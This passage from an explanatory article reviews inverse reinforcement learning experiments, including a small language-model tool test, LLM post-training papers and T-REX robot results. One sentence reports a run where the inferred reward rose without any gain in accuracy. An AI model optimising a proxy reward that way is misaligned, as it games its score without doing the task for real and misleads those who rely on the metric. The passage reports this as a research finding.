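They also ran a test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Each task was a chain of up to five calculations using tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five demonstrators called one tool correctly and the other four incorrectly. When all five contributed, most examples of each tool were therefore wrong, so a learner that copied the most common behaviour would fail.

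The test measured how often the inferred scoring model gave a fully correct answer a higher score than one with at most one error. This rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32.3%, worse than the 50% expected by chance. Part of the gain came from giving the method extra information, an upper limit on how bad each demonstrator is.

A learner that could use all five tools would easily outperform any of these demonstrators. But Kim and colleagues tested only the inferred scoring model and didn't train a language model to optimise its scores. A scoring model that gives the wrong answer a higher score a quarter of the time might not remain useful under much optimisation.

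### Language models trained on demonstrations

Other recent studies do optimise the rewards they infer. Many uses of language models lack answers that a program can check. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes learning rewards from demonstrations as an alternative to asking people to compare responses. The usual starting point is supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning applied to text.

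Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of an IRL method. A fine-tuned model therefore contains an implicit reward for each token, or piece of text, it produces. They extract this reward by comparing the model with a baseline, then train the model further to maximise it. The further-trained models consistently beat the original fine-tuned models on instruction-following tests. The extra training used no new human feedback, so the gain came from using the same demonstrations better.

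*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes PARED, which learns a reward from a small set of features of each response by finding the combination that best separates expert demonstrations from the model's own responses. The reward improved both untuned models and models that had already been supervised fine-tuned. It worked both for choosing among several responses and for further training. Limiting the reward to a few features makes it easier to interpret, but also builds in a judgement about what might matter.

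For reasoning problems, researchers can compare the inferred reward with the share of correct answers. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training on inferred rewards beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. That count uses the level of reward detail that worked best for each combination. In one run on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the inferred reward rose without a matching gain in accuracy.

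All three papers compare the learner with a clone or another model, not with the people or programs that produced the demonstrations. A learner can beat a clone and still fall short of the demonstrator, because a clone can be much worse than its demonstrator, as it was in HalfCheetah.

### Data, skill and the true score

Training the demonstrators on a known score makes the comparison fair, but it also makes the problem easier. A half-trained program errs because its training is incomplete, and it lacks the habits and mixed motives that people have. A person who plays Qbert for fun might not consider scoring points in an endless loop an improvement.

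The experiments also provide little evidence about how the learner's advantage depends on both the amount of data and the demonstrator's skill. The T-REX robot tests changed both at once. The researchers ranked recordings of an agent made during its training and gave the learner the worst 9, then larger sets that included better ones. Besides the rankings, the learner received a standard penalty for using too much force. The score is the distance the robot travelled. The last column shows how far T-REX closed the gap between the best demonstration's score and that of an agent trained on the true reward.

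| Robot | Recordings | Best demonstration | T-REX | Agent trained on true reward | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 | 18% |
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 199.1 | 11% |
| HalfCheetah | 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 | 49% |
| Hopper | 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 | 93% |
| Hopper | 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 15.9 | 45% |
| Hopper | 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 | 98% |
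| Ant (four-legged) | 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 | 2% |
| Ant (four-legged) | 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 | −37% |

For HalfCheetah and Hopper, the largest sets of recordings closed the gap the most. But those sets also came from better demonstrators, so the results can't show whether the extra recordings or the better demonstrators helped.

Demonstrator skill also affected how the learner moved. In HalfCheetah's worst recordings the robot crawled, and T-REX learned from them to crawl faster. From the best set it learned a nearly optimal gait. With recordings ranked by when the agent produced them instead of by score, T-REX also beat the best demonstration in every case except the larger Ant set. Watching an agent improve can therefore replace explicit feedback, as it does in Ramponi and colleagues' method.

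A few studies vary one factor while holding the other fixed. In Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis' Space Invaders test, the expert always scored 95, and the learner scored 115 with 15,000 recorded steps, 170 with 30,000 and 186 with 100,000. More data helped, but by less each time. This learner also had access to the true reward. In the maze where the robot could accelerate harder than its teacher, 200 demonstrations worked as well as 800. The same researchers also varied how tightly they restricted the teacher, but in a different task.

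None of these experiments keeps the amount of data fixed while bringing the demonstrator close to optimal, which is where Kosoy expects errors in the inferred utility to cancel the gain. The larger Ant set shows that errors can cancel it even when the demonstrator is far from optimal. The best demonstration in that set covered less than a third of the distance achieved by an agent trained on the true reward. But the inferred reward matched the true one poorly, and the learner travelled 7.3 units, compared with 54.6 in the best demonstration.
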